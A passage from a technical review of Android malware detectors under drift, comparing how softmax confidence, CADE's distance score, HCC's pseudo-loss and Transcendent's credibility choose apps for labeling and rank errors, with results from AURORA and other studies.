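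The way they trained the multiclass network probably contributed. It tended to label everything harmless, so they put equal numbers of apps from each class in every batch. With 121 families in the AndroZoo training data, harmless apps then made up less than 1 percent of a batch, so training put little weight on distinguishing them from malware. The SVM on the network's embeddings had a higher F1 than the network itself in only three of eight comparisons, although the SVM raised far fewer false alarms on AndroZoo.

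The other baseline is a version of CADE whose classifier takes the contrastive embeddings as input. It beat the original CADE at every budget on both datasets. With 50 labels on APIGraph, F1 rose from 0.717 to 0.86. Chen and colleagues had also replaced the SVM with a neural network, changed the encoder's design and tuned the training, so the gain can't be attributed to the embeddings alone. Both versions used the same formula to choose apps, so a detector's F1 can change greatly for other reasons.

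The next table compares this version with a neural network that reads raw features and chooses apps by confidence. Each month, both continued training from the previous month's weights (a warm start).

| Labels a month | F1, APIGraph: CADE on embeddings | F1, APIGraph: confidence | F1, AndroZoo: CADE on embeddings | F1, AndroZoo: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.863 | 0.849 | 0.675 | 0.628 |
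| 100 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.709 | 0.640 |
| 200 | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| 400 | 0.906 | 0.892 | 0.680 | 0.755 |

CADE now wins six of the eight comparisons, after losing all eight with an SVM on raw features. But some of these results look unstable. With 400 labels on AndroZoo, CADE's F1 was 0.680 with a warm start but 0.779 when Chen and colleagues retrained from scratch each month. They don't report how much results varied between runs, so the small gaps may be noise.

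A third set of results supports embeddings more clearly. Chen and colleagues trained linear SVMs on raw features and on embeddings from their hierarchical contrastive loss, and used Transcendent's credibility score to choose which apps to label for both. The embeddings gave a higher F1 in seven of eight comparisons, with gains of 0.06 to 0.10 on AndroZoo. With 200 labels on AndroZoo, the SVM on embeddings reached 0.803, almost matching HCC's 0.805. Unlike the multiclass network, this encoder had learned to separate harmless apps from malicious ones.

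### Why a better detector doesn't prove a better score

HCC differs from the SVM with the confidence rule in its encoder, classifier, training procedure and choice of apps to label. It is also trained on family labels, which the SVM doesn't use. Any of these differences could explain HCC's lower FNR.

Chen and colleagues separated some of the causes in an ablation, which removes or replaces one component at a time. They used APIGraph with 200 labels a month.

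| Detector | Rule | FNR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Confidence | 14.1% | 0.885 |
| HCC | Confidence | 11.9% | 0.915 |
| HCC | Transcendent's credibility | 12.3% | 0.910 |
| Contrastive classifier without the hierarchy | Pseudo-loss | 11.0% | 0.916 |
| HCC | Pseudo-loss | 9.4% | 0.927 |

Replacing the SVM with HCC while still choosing apps by confidence raised F1 by 0.030. Choosing them by pseudo-loss instead added another 0.012. So most of the improvement in F1 came from the new detector, although pseudo-loss accounted for about half of the reduction in missed malware.

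The three HCC rows are the paper's best evidence that the pseudo-loss selects useful apps. But they come from one dataset and one budget, and the ablation doesn't test the pseudo-loss without its cross-entropy part. It therefore can't show whether the distances alone would do better than softmax confidence or only help when combined with it.

Even with the same network design, the comparison doesn't stay controlled for long, because the apps chosen in July change the encoder that computes the scores in August. The APIGraph test lasted 66 months, so by the end the two rules were scoring apps with networks trained on different data.

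A score that ranks errors well can still select a redundant set of apps to label. Suppose a detector misclassifies 50 nearly identical apps from one family and 10 apps from each of five other families. With a budget of 50 labels, one score might select the first 50 apps and another the other 50. Both select only errors, but the second set provides training examples from five families instead of one. Some selection rules are designed to favor variety. CoreSet, a distance-based rule described in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), picks each app to be as far as possible from those already chosen.

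Chen and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of apps to label can matter. In June 2014, both HCC and the SVM missed every app from a ransomware family called Mecor, which made up 47 percent of the missed malware. The pseudo-loss selected some Mecor apps that month, and HCC's F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The SVM's confidence rule selected none, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. The pseudo-loss flagged some important errors, but this comparison doesn't show how HCC's own softmax confidence would have ranked the same apps. That would require comparing the pseudo-loss and softmax confidence on the same predictions, as Herzog and colleagues later did.

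### Later comparisons of distance and confidence

HCC scored lower on AndroZoo in two reruns than in the original paper. With 400 labels a month, Chen and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.858. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, got 0.756 after excluding the validation data from retraining, and Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, got 0.760. HCC's lead over an SVM with the confidence rule was about 0.05 in the *CITADEL* rerun, compared with 0.12 in the original paper. On APIGraph, both reruns came within about 0.01 of the original F1.

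*HYDRA* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares HCC with a version of CADE that classifies embeddings, using Android apps from 2012 to 2022. HCC missed less malware at all four labeling budgets in both test periods. With 100 labels a month, it missed 38.9 percent of malware from 2013 to 2015, compared with 44.0 percent for CADE. This again compares whole systems. The paper's F1 scores are also hard to use because they don't all seem to measure the same thing. In the same test, its SVM has an F1 of about 0.90 despite missing 61 percent of malware. With one malicious app in ten, the SVM's error rates imply an F1 of about 0.46 for the malicious class.

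CITADEL offers a better test because it changes the selection rule but keeps the learning method fixed. One rule chooses apps with a small softmax margin (the difference between the two class probabilities), and another chooses apps whose embeddings are far from the nearest labeled app. Haque and colleagues tested these rules with 400 labels a month on APIGraph, on LAMDA, a collection of about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, and on a smaller set of apps with MaMaDroid features.

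| Rule | F1, APIGraph | F1, MaMaDroid | F1, LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.799 | 0.278 | 0.361 |
| Small softmax margin | 0.923 | 0.427 | 0.757 |
| Large embedding distance | 0.921 | 0.431 | 0.753 |
| Confidence below 0.75 | 0.851 | 0.284 | 0.691 |
| All three scores combined | 0.930 | 0.446 | 0.770 |

Margin and distance were nearly tied on all three datasets, and both were far better than random choice. Combining the scores helped a little, which suggests that distance and softmax output carry partly different information.

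The poor result for low confidence is odd because, with two classes, the margin is twice the confidence minus 1, so both rank apps identically. The 0.75 cut-off, or some other difference in how Haque and colleagues applied the low-confidence rule, must explain why the results differ. Their combined score also counts softmax confidence twice and distance once, since confidence and margin give the same ranking.

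Han and colleagues compared the pseudo-loss with a confidence rule for a linear SVM trained on HCC's embeddings. They ran each method five times on AndroZoo, on APIGraph and on a version of APIGraph with yearly instead of monthly retraining. The pseudo-loss had the higher average F1 in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the gap exceeded 0.02 only once. In ten comparisons, it was smaller than the standard deviation of the SVM's results. The two methods also used different classifiers, so even these small gaps may not be due to the uncertainty scores.

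With the confidence rule on AndroZoo, the same kind of SVM scored 0.14 to 0.16 higher in F1 on HCC's embeddings than on raw features. Han and colleagues had compressed the raw features to 500 numbers, which may have exaggerated the gap, since the SVM's F1 was much lower than in the original HCC paper. On APIGraph, the embeddings raised F1 by at most 0.03, and with yearly retraining they lowered it by 0.02 to 0.06. Han and colleagues suggest that contrastive embeddings work better under gradual drift than under abrupt change.

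Their own method, ALPHA, first chooses apps from regions where the training data are sparse, then apps whose predicted label would often change if the classifier's weights varied slightly. The latter tend to lie near the decision boundary. Removing each stage in turn gives a comparison of the two signals:

| Dataset and features | Sparse regions only, F1 at 50 / 400 labels | Near the boundary only, F1 at 50 / 400 labels |
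|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo, raw features | 0.649 / 0.694 | 0.547 / 0.650 |
| AndroZoo, HCC embeddings | 0.686 / 0.768 | 0.691 / 0.764 |
| APIGraph, raw features | 0.847 / 0.871 | 0.876 / 0.897 |
| APIGraph, HCC embeddings | 0.889 / 0.920 | 0.898 / 0.923 |

Choosing from sparse regions had a clear advantage only for AndroZoo with raw features. Han and colleagues measured about 2.4 times as much drift in AndroZoo as in APIGraph, so distance from the training data may be most useful when drift is strong and the encoder hasn't already compensated for it. But the sparse-region stage also groups the unfamiliar apps into clusters and labels only one app from each, and the resulting variety could explain part of the advantage.

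## AURORA: two confidence scores compared on the same malware predictions

In AURORA, a framework for evaluating malware detectors, Herzog and colleagues compare two uncertainty scores on the same predictions. If they instead used each score to pick apps for labeling, the detector would change too, because it retrains on the apps picked. For CADE, they compare softmax confidence with CADE's own score, which uses distances to class centroids. For HCC, they compare softmax confidence with the pseudo-loss, which combines distances to nearby training apps with a softmax term. They first posted the study in May 2025 and had added more detectors and a newer dataset by October 2026.

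### The monthly test

The newer dataset, Hypercube, is a collection of Android apps from 2021 to 2024. About one in ten is malicious. The malicious and harmless apps come from the same market, so a detector can't succeed by learning which market an app came from.

Every detector started with 67,953 labeled apps from 2021. Herzog and colleagues used the first half of 2022 for tuning and measured performance over the next 30 months, through December 2024. They ran each detector with five random seeds. Each month, a detector classified the new apps, received the true labels of the 400 it classified with the least confidence, and updated itself. The number of new apps fell from about 5,600 to 1,700 a month over the test.

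AURORA used three metrics to measure how well the confidence scores ranked errors: E-AURC (lower is better), failure AUROC, and error capture, which is the share of a month's errors that fall among the 400 most uncertain apps.

AURORA computes each measure within a month and then averages over months. If all 30 months were pooled, only 3.7 percent of the pairs of wrong and right predictions would come from the same month. A pooled failure AUROC would therefore mostly compare apps from different months, which an analyst never has to choose between.

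### Softmax against the native scores

The table gives the results for 400 labels a month, with E-AURC multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Score | E-AURC | Error capture | Failure AUROC, first six months | Failure AUROC, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | Softmax | 7.04 | 21.4% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| CADE | Distance | 8.20 | 18.0% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| HCC | Softmax | 5.36 | 27.4% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
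| HCC | Pseudo-loss | 7.12 | 17.2% | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Softmax confidence had the better E-AURC and error capture for both detectors. HCC's pseudo-loss already contains a softmax term, and adding the distances to it made the ranking worse than softmax confidence alone.

The native scores also got worse over time. CADE's distance began slightly ahead of softmax but ended behind it, and HCC's pseudo-loss ended slightly below chance.

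None of these scores is good in absolute terms. A random choice of 400 apps would capture 11.7 percent of the errors, and CADE's two scores captured less than twice that share. In many months, a perfect score could capture nearly all the errors. For example, a month with 3,400 apps and an 8 percent error rate has about 270 errors, which would all fit among the 400 most uncertain apps. None of the sixteen scores that Herzog and colleagues tested on Hypercube captured a third of the errors.

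CADE's distance was arguably worse than a random ranking. CADE's classifier was wrong on about 8.1 percent of apps, and a random ranking has an E-AURC of about 7.8 at that error rate. Softmax was slightly better than random, at 7.04, while distance was worse, at 8.20. Distance still had a failure AUROC just above 0.5, because that metric doesn't give extra weight to errors among the most trusted predictions.

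### Errors at ordinary distances

CADE's most trusted predictions were wrong about twice as often as randomly chosen ones. Herzog and colleagues took the 1 percent of apps whose distances were most typical of the training data and found that 16.8 percent of the predictions on them were wrong, compared with the 8.1 percent expected from a random choice. The 1 percent with the highest softmax confidence had an error rate of 9.5 percent, so softmax was not much use at this end of the ranking either.

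One percent is 17 to 56 apps a month, or roughly a thousand over the 30 months, so the result doesn't come from a few unusual apps.

Errors were more common than average both at distances typical of the training data and at unusual distances. Herzog and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that errors concentrate at typical distances, the opposite of what CADE assumes. The 400 most uncertain apps made up 11.7 percent of a month on average and contained 18.0 percent of the errors, which implies an error rate of about 12 percent. The same calculation gives a rate of roughly 7 percent for the apps in between. CADE's distance was therefore a partly valid sign of error for unfamiliar apps, but badly misleading for the most familiar ones.

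Missed malware can explain why errors occur at ordinary distances. CADE's classifier had an F1 of 0.38 for malicious apps and an error rate of 8.1 percent. If one app in ten is malicious, these figures imply that it caught only about a quarter of the malware and that missed malware made up the great majority of its errors. When a classifier mistakes malware for harmless software, the malware's embedding may well lie among those of harmless apps, as it did for many Admogo apps in the test by Chen and colleagues.

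CADE's formula may add to the problem, although Herzog and colleagues didn't test this. The score compares an app with every training group and keeps the best match. On Hypercube, the groups were the harmless apps, each labeled malware family, and malware without a family label. The best match need not agree with the classifier's prediction. Suppose the classifier labels an app harmless, and the app has these distances:

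| Training group | App's distance to the centroid | Median distance | MAD | Deviation in MADs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless apps | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A malware family | 2.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The app is unusual for a harmless app but typical of the malware family, so the label is probably wrong. CADE still gives it a score of 0.2 and treats it as familiar. An app is more likely to match one of the groups as the number of groups grows.

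Confident errors also occurred on datasets other than Hypercube and with softmax confidence as well as distance scores. An appendix figure plots the error rate among accepted apps on three older datasets, for detectors that received 50 labels a month. One of these datasets contains apps from 2014 to 2018 and is called Transcendent, like the drift detector. On it, HCC with its pseudo-loss and CADE with softmax confidence both had error rates above 12 percent when they accepted less than 2 percent of the apps.

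### Why recalibration can't repair a bad ranking

An engineer who discovers that a score's most trusted predictions are often wrong might try to recalibrate it. Rabanser and Papernot explain why this seldom helps. They study the gap between a selective classifier and an ideal one that accepts predictions in exact order of correctness, and they divide the gap into five parts:

- **Bayes noise:** the input doesn't determine the label, so even the best possible model would make some errors.
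- **Approximation error:** the model isn't flexible enough to represent the best classifier.
- **Ranking error:** the score puts predictions in the wrong order.
- **Statistical noise:** the data are finite, so estimates vary by chance.
- **Implementation or shift slack:** training was imperfect, or the data have changed.

Most recalibration methods are monotone, meaning that they can change the confidence scores but not the ranking of predictions. At any given coverage, the classifier therefore accepts the same predictions as before.

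When apps were ranked by CADE's distance, the error rate was about 17 percent for the most typical 1 percent, 7 percent for those in the middle and 12 percent for the most unusual. A monotone calibration method could turn the distances into more accurate probabilities, but it would still have to assign the most typical apps at least as much confidence as those in the middle, despite their higher error rate.

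Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports that only non-monotone or feature-aware calibrators reduced the ranking error. A non-monotone calibrator could rank CADE's most typical apps below the others. A feature-aware one could use information about the app as well as the score. Both need labeled examples of right and wrong predictions and would fail if the pattern of errors later changed. The thesis treats distribution shift as a separate source of loss that calls for more robust training.

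This concern seems realistic, because the failure AUROC of HCC's pseudo-loss fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six. A correction learned from HCC's early mistakes might not have suited the later ones. Herzog and colleagues didn't test one.

### What could tilt the comparison

Comparing two scores on the same predictions removes the effect of the classifier's accuracy, but one of the scores was also used to choose which apps to label for training the classifier. On Hypercube, CADE selected apps by its distance score, and HCC selected them by the gap between the logits, which ranks apps in the same order as softmax confidence when there are two classes. Labeling the apps that a score flags could train the detector to avoid the errors that the score is good at finding, which would make the score look worse in later months.

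This could have put distance at a disadvantage for CADE. For HCC, however, the same effect would have worked against softmax, which still did better, and by a wider margin. The bias could also run the other way, for example if labels near the decision boundary make softmax confidence more informative. Settling this would take runs that choose the labels using the other score or at random. An anonymous reviewer asked for a random control, but Herzog and colleagues didn't add one.

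The HCC on Hypercube also differs from the published method because Herzog and colleagues trained it only on the labels "harmless" and "malicious", without malware families. Minimizing its contrastive loss therefore did not require a cluster for each family. The pseudo-loss might work better with the embeddings it was designed for. CADE used family labels on Hypercube, so this objection doesn't apply to its distance.

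The size of the labeling budget matters too. The next table gives the E-AURC on Hypercube for all four budgets.

| Labels a month | CADE, softmax | CADE, distance | HCC, softmax | HCC, pseudo-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.84 | 8.27 | 6.88 | 6.56 |
| 100 | 7.53 | 7.93 | 6.42 | 6.40 |
| 200 | 7.45 | 7.77 | 5.95 | 6.32 |
| 400 | 7.04 | 8.20 | 5.36 | 7.12 |

For CADE, softmax confidence did better than the distance score at every label budget. For HCC, the pseudo-loss was slightly better than softmax at 50 labels and nearly equal at 100. But softmax captured more errors among the most uncertain apps, with 5.9 percent against 4.3 at 50 labels and 10.2 percent against 7.3 at 100. An analyst who could only review a short list of uncertain apps would therefore have done better with softmax at both budgets.

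The results for the lower budgets come from a separate set of runs, so the extra labels may not have caused the rise in pseudo-loss from 6.32 to 7.12.

### A plain network ranks its errors better

DeepDrebin, one of the simplest detectors, had the best E-AURC on Hypercube with 400 labels, at 4.53. It is an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units and no contrastive loss, and it doesn't need family labels. Herzog and colleagues ranked its predictions by softmax confidence.

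DeepDrebin's F1 was about 0.38, close to CADE's 0.38 and HCC's 0.39, so a much higher detection rate doesn't explain this result. DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest F1 at about 0.44, but its E-AURC was 5.40. At every budget, the detector with the highest F1 had a less reliable ranking than at least one other detector.

The result weakens the case for using contrastive training to improve uncertainty estimates. CADE and HCC both use it to make distances in the embedding more informative, but on Hypercube neither their distances nor their softmax scores ranked errors as well as DeepDrebin's softmax. The extra training also takes much longer. In an earlier version of the AURORA study, runs with 200 labels a month on the Transcendent dataset took about 20 minutes for DeepDrebin, 8.8 hours for HCC and 28.8 hours for a CADE that retrained from scratch each month.

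Comparisons between detectors are less reliable than comparisons between two scores on the same predictions, because E-AURC also depends on the error rate. When Herzog and colleagues reran the same configurations, they reproduced HCC's results exactly but not DeepDrebin's, because they hadn't kept the version of the code that trained it. DeepDrebin's scores in the separate runs with fewer labels ranged from 4.69 to 5.07, still well below those of CADE and HCC.

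The drift detector Transcendent did about as well as DeepDrebin when Herzog and colleagues built it on the same type of network. With five networks trained on different parts of the data, its E-AURC was 4.95 against DeepDrebin's 5.07 at 50 labels, and 4.77 against 4.69 at 200. A native score can therefore match softmax when it builds on the classifier's own output, as Transcendent's does.

Even the better scores left many errors among the most confident predictions. For all scores except CADE's two and the pseudo-loss, the error rate in the most confident tenth of apps ranged from 3.4 to 7.0 percent, compared with about 8 percent overall.

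### Reversals on older datasets

Herzog and colleagues repeated the comparison on AndroZoo, APIGraph and the Transcendent dataset, measuring performance over 17, 65 and 35 months respectively. This time they trained HCC with family labels. The table shows E-AURC for the smallest and largest budgets.

| Dataset | Labels a month | CADE, softmax | CADE, distance | HCC, softmax | HCC, pseudo-loss | DeepDrebin, softmax |
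|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 50 | 5.43 | 5.95 | 1.34 | 1.27 | 5.34 |
| AndroZoo | 400 | 3.66 | 3.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 2.42 |
| APIGraph | 50 | 4.15 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| APIGraph | 400 | 3.81 | 1.73 | 1.55 | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| Transcendent | 50 | 6.11 | 4.65 | 2.73 | 4.47 | 1.42 |
| Transcendent | 400 | 4.11 | 3.77 | 1.80 | 3.55 | 0.66 |

For CADE, distance beat softmax at all four budgets on both APIGraph and the Transcendent dataset. With Hypercube included, each score won eight of the sixteen comparisons, and distance had the widest margins, on APIGraph. The ordering of CADE's two scores therefore doesn't carry over between datasets, although Herzog and colleagues say that the ordering of confidence quality largely does. Their claim may be fair for the detectors as a group.

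On APIGraph, distance scored higher than softmax confidence for CADE mainly because softmax did worse than chance. With 400 labels, softmax had a failure AUROC of 0.31 in the first six months and 0.32 in the last six, so wrong predictions usually had higher confidence than right ones. Reversing the softmax ranking would have given 0.69 and 0.68. Distance had 0.65 and 0.55, better than chance but far below DeepDrebin's 0.86 and 0.90. Softmax probably failed because of how CADE's classifier was trained, since it worked well for an ordinary network on the same apps.

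HCC's results favor softmax more clearly. Softmax did better in nine of the sixteen comparisons, and by larger margins. The pseudo-loss's largest lead was 0.36, on APIGraph with 400 labels, while softmax led by at least 1.46 at every budget on the Transcendent dataset. On AndroZoo, the pseudo-loss did better in all four comparisons, but by at most 0.07.

The pseudo-loss beat softmax by the widest margin on APIGraph with 400 labels, where HCC itself performed poorly. HCC's F1 fell from 0.913 with 200 labels to 0.857 with 400, and an earlier version of the study reports that its F1 varied about four times as much from month to month as it had with fewer labels. Many apps also had tied softmax scores, which can't rank them. Ties don't fully explain the result, because they were also a problem with 200 labels, where softmax had the better E-AURC. The May 2025 version already included this reversal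 and the one for CADE on the same dataset.

On the Transcendent dataset with 100 labels, the pseudo-loss and softmax captured almost the same share of errors (20.5 and 20.7 percent) and had almost the same failure AUROC in both periods. But the pseudo-loss had a worse E-AURC, 4.41 compared with 2.58 for softmax. The difference must come largely from wrong predictions that the pseudo-loss ranked as most reliable, perhaps on malware deep inside the harmless region, which its distance terms don't detect.

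According to the earlier version, both detectors used their native scores to choose which apps to label in these runs on the three older datasets, so softmax confidence never affected which labels they were trained on. HCC's run on Hypercube has the opposite problem.

DeepDrebin's lead didn't hold everywhere either. On AndroZoo with 50 labels, its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, and its E-AURC was 5.34, compared with 1.46 for a linear SVM. The SVM measured uncertainty by how close an app lay to its decision boundary. With 400 labels, the SVM had an E-AURC of 0.71, better than both of HCC's scores. On AndroZoo, closeness to the boundary was a useful sign of error for some classifiers but not all.

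CADE's distance did better on the two datasets that end in 2018, and softmax did better on the two that begin in 2019 or later. In the test by He and colleagues, softmax also overtook distance after 2018. Newer malware may be harder to recognize by its distance from known apps, but the datasets also differ in how Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors and how often the detectors were wrong.

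## AURORA: what rejecting uncertain apps does to detection and workload

A deployed detector must handle each app as it arrives, before anyone can rank the whole month's apps. Herzog and colleagues therefore also simulated a detector that keeps its own label for most apps and refers the rest to analysts. They measured F1 for malicious apps on the predictions it kept. On Hypercube, the native scores gave a higher F1 than softmax confidence, although softmax had done better on E-AURC and error capture.

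### A threshold set on the last six months

At the start of each month, the simulation pools the uncertainty scores from the previous six months and sets its threshold at the 2,400th largest, which would have referred about 400 apps a month over that period. The simulation then refers every app in the new month that scores above the threshold. Setting the threshold requires no labels. The referrals don't affect training, so a detector's two scores still apply to the same predictions.

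In the table, one point is 0.01 of F1.

| Detector | Score | F1, all apps | F1, kept apps | Change in points | Apps referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | Softmax | 0.383 | 0.027 | −35.5 | 23.6% |
| CADE | Distance | 0.383 | 0.425 | +4.2 | 12.7% |
| HCC | Softmax | 0.391 | 0.258 | −13.3 | 10.2% |
| HCC | Pseudo-loss | 0.391 | 0.432 | +4.1 | 16.2% |
| DeepDrebin | Softmax | 0.385 | 0.311 | −7.4 | 9.9% |

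CADE's softmax figure needs the most caution. It covers 119 of 150 seed-months (30 months with five random seeds each), because Herzog and colleagues excluded the 31 in which the detector kept fewer than 20 apps. Many apps also had tied scores, which a threshold can't separate, so the threshold missed its target by 49 percent on average even in the months used to set it. HCC's result has neither problem, so the reversal doesn't depend on CADE.

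### How catching more errors can lower F1

F1 depends on true positives (TP, detected malware), false positives (FP, false alarms) and false negatives (FN, missed malware):

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

F1 excludes correctly labeled harmless apps. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 apps in a month, with 30 true positives, 10 false positives and 50 false negatives. Its F1 is 60/120, or 0.50. One uncertainty score rejects 20 apps, of which 12 are true positives and 8 are errors. The remaining apps include 18 true positives and 52 errors, so F1 falls to 0.41. Another score rejects 3 missed malware apps and 17 correctly labeled harmless apps. F1 rises to 0.51, although this score caught 3 errors and the first caught 8.

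F1 on the kept apps rises only if rejection removes a larger share of the errors than of the true positives. Rejection based on the first score removed 13 percent of the errors but 40 percent of the true positives.

This rule gives a rough idea of what happened to HCC. Its 400 least confident predictions each month contained about 27 percent of its errors. If rejecting by softmax confidence withheld a similar share of errors in the simulation, the drop in F1 from 0.391 to 0.258 implies that it also withheld about 60 percent of the correct detections. If rejecting by pseudo-loss withheld a fifth of the errors, the rise in F1 to 0.432 implies that it withheld only about 5 percent of the correct detections.

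Low softmax confidence probably marks many borderline detections. The few Hypercube apps that the detectors label malicious may lie just across the decision boundary, while much of the missed malware lies far from it, among the harmless apps. Herzog and colleagues note that a score flagging only apps labeled harmless can't lose a detection. Their tables don't split the referred apps by predicted label, so this explanation of the HCC and CADE results is an inference.

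Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, describe a similar effect outside malware. Average accuracy rose on all five of their image and text datasets as the classifier rejected its less confident predictions. But for a network that predicted hair color from celebrity photographs, accuracy fell on the group where it was already lowest.

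Their explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence of a prediction, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose the margins of malicious apps follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The detector then catches 25 percent of the malware. If it refers every app with a confidence below 1, the apps it keeps include 9 percent of all malware, labeled correctly, and another 50 percent, labeled incorrectly. The detection rate among the malware it keeps is therefore only 15 percent. Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy before any referral determines whether referring apps helps or hurts, provided the margin distribution is symmetric and meets a further condition on its shape.

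### Smaller quotas and older datasets

The reversal on Hypercube also appeared with 50, 100 and 200 labels a month and a matching quota of referrals. Referring apps by softmax confidence lowered F1 for CADE and HCC at every budget, while using their native scores raised it. With 50 labels, the effects on HCC were still small: softmax lowered F1 by 1.0 point and the pseudo-loss raised it by 0.2.

The older datasets give a different picture. The table shows the change in F1, in points, with a quota of 400.

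| Dataset | CADE, softmax | CADE, distance | HCC, softmax | HCC, pseudo-loss | DeepDrebin, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | −35.5 | +4.2 | −13.3 | +4.1 | −7.4 |
| AndroZoo | −1.2 | −11.5 | −30.9 | −33.4 | +11.0 |
| APIGraph | +0.9 | −16.9 | +2.3 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Transcendent | −18.0 | −4.3 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +4.5 |

Tied scores make four of these figures unreliable: CADE's softmax on Hypercube, HCC's softmax on APIGraph, and both HCC's softmax and CADE's distance on the Transcendent dataset.

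On APIGraph, the pattern for CADE's two scores reverses. Distance captured more errors than softmax and had the better E-AURC, but rejecting apps by distance lowered F1 by 16.9 points. Distance-based rejection therefore doesn't reliably protect detections, since it can also reject malware that the detector labeled correctly.

DeepDrebin gained from softmax referrals on all three older datasets, at every budget. Its F1 before any referral was also much higher on these datasets, at 0.54 to 0.93 across the four budgets, compared with 0.30 to 0.39 on Hypercube. This fits Jones and colleagues' explanation that declining predictions hurts most where the classifier was already usually wrong. HCC's large losses on AndroZoo don't fit it, since its F1 there was 0.845. But AndroZoo has few apps per month, so 400 referrals were 37 percent of an average month's total, enough to include most of the detected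 malware.

### Why the workload misses the quota

On Hypercube, 400 apps were on average 11.7 percent of a month's arrivals. CADE referred 23.6 percent of apps to analysts with softmax (993 a month) and 12.7 percent with distance (462 a month). HCC referred 10.2 percent with softmax and 16.2 percent with the pseudo-loss.

One cause of the shortfall is that fewer apps arrive each month. If the last six months averaged 3,000 apps each, the threshold refers the most uncertain 13.3 percent, or about 400 a month. In a new month with 2,400 apps and the same spread of scores, it refers 320. Thirteen of the sixteen scores in the study referred too few apps on average, and all but one of those thirteen fell further behind the quota over time.

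The scores can also shift. Suppose the threshold is a confidence of 0.95, which corresponds to a logit gap of 2.9. If retraining halves every logit gap, the same threshold now sends analysts every app whose gap used to be below 5.9. The apps keep their order, so E-AURC and error capture stay the same, but the analysts' workload may multiply. CADE is especially prone to such shifts because it retrains from scratch every month. Drift can have a similar effect on a distance score if new apps lie farther from the training data than those of the last six months. HCC's pseudo-loss exceeded its quota by a growing margin over the 30 months.

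Herzog and colleagues compared the six-month threshold with a threshold set once, on the first half of 2022, and with another that was reset each month on all earlier months. The table gives the change in F1, with referrals per month in brackets.

| Detector and score | Set once | All earlier months | Last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADE, softmax | −31.9 (775) | −35.6 (843) | −35.5 (993) |
| CADE, distance | +1.4 (196) | +2.1 (276) | +4.2 (462) |
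| HCC, softmax | −2.6 (145) | −5.9 (226) | −13.3 (352) |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | +14.6 (1,159) | +7.7 (867) | +4.1 (570) |

Rejecting apps by softmax confidence lowers F1 and rejecting them by the native scores raises it under all three rules, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how many apps are referred to analysts. The pseudo-loss's 14.6-point gain came from referring 38 percent of all apps, nearly three times the quota.

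Poor thresholds don't explain softmax's losses in general. Herzog and colleagues also computed F1 after removing exactly the 400 most uncertain apps of each month, which is possible only in hindsight. F1 on the kept apps was then 1.8 points lower on average across the sixteen scores, and the ranking of the scores barely changed.

### Transcendent's credibility score

Transcendent had the largest gains on Hypercube, 6.0 to 7.0 points in its four versions. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, designed it to reject predictions on drifting apps. It needs a measure of nonconformity, meaning how poorly an app fits a class. For a linear SVM, this can be how close the app lies to the decision boundary. Transcendent then compares the new app with calibration apps, which it holds out of training:

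credibility = share of calibration apps in the predicted class that fit the class no better than the new app

If five of the seven calibration apps in an app's predicted class lie at least as close to the boundary as that app does, its credibility is 5/7, or 0.71. A low value means the app is unusual for its predicted class.

Credibility can order apps differently from softmax confidence because it compares each app only with calibration apps from its predicted class. Suppose the calibration malware has logit gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and the harmless calibration apps have gaps of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A new app with a gap of 1.5 has a softmax confidence of 0.82 whichever label it gets. If it is labeled malicious, its credibility is 0.6, because three of the five malware apps have gaps of 1.5 or less. If it is labeled harmless, its credibility is 0, because all the harmless apps have larger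 gaps. Transcendent would refer the app if it were labeled harmless, but might accept a malicious label.

Results from the original study support this explanation. Barbero and colleagues trained a linear SVM on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on the next four years without retraining. In the version with a single calibration set, the rejected apps had an F1 of 0 in every month, so they included no correctly detected malware. When the SVM's output probabilities decided which apps to reject, the rejected apps had an average F1 of 0.43, so they included many correct detections.

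Barbero and colleagues conclude that the SVM would have misclassified every app rejected for low credibility. An F1 of 0 on those apps doesn't show this, because it would also be 0 if the SVM had correctly labeled some harmless apps among them.

Transcendent reported much larger gains than AURORA. With several calibration sets and a majority vote, its average F1 rose from 0.48 on all apps to 0.95 on the kept ones, compared with a rise from 0.46 to 0.53 when probabilities were used to reject apps. But Transcendent used labeled apps to choose a separate threshold for each class, maximizing F1 on the kept apps while rejecting fewer than 15 percent. The rejection rate started near that limit and rose each year. In AURORA, Herzog and colleagues used Transcendent's credibility with their own threshold, which they set without labels.

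The best version on Hypercube used five networks of DeepDrebin's type. Its F1 rose from 0.384 to 0.454, the highest of any score, and it referred 11.4 percent of apps, close to the quota. However, its 400 most uncertain apps contained only 26.7 percent of the errors, compared with 30.3 percent for DeepDrebin's. The two detectors also trained on different apps, because each selected which apps to label.

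### Counting the apps that analysts review

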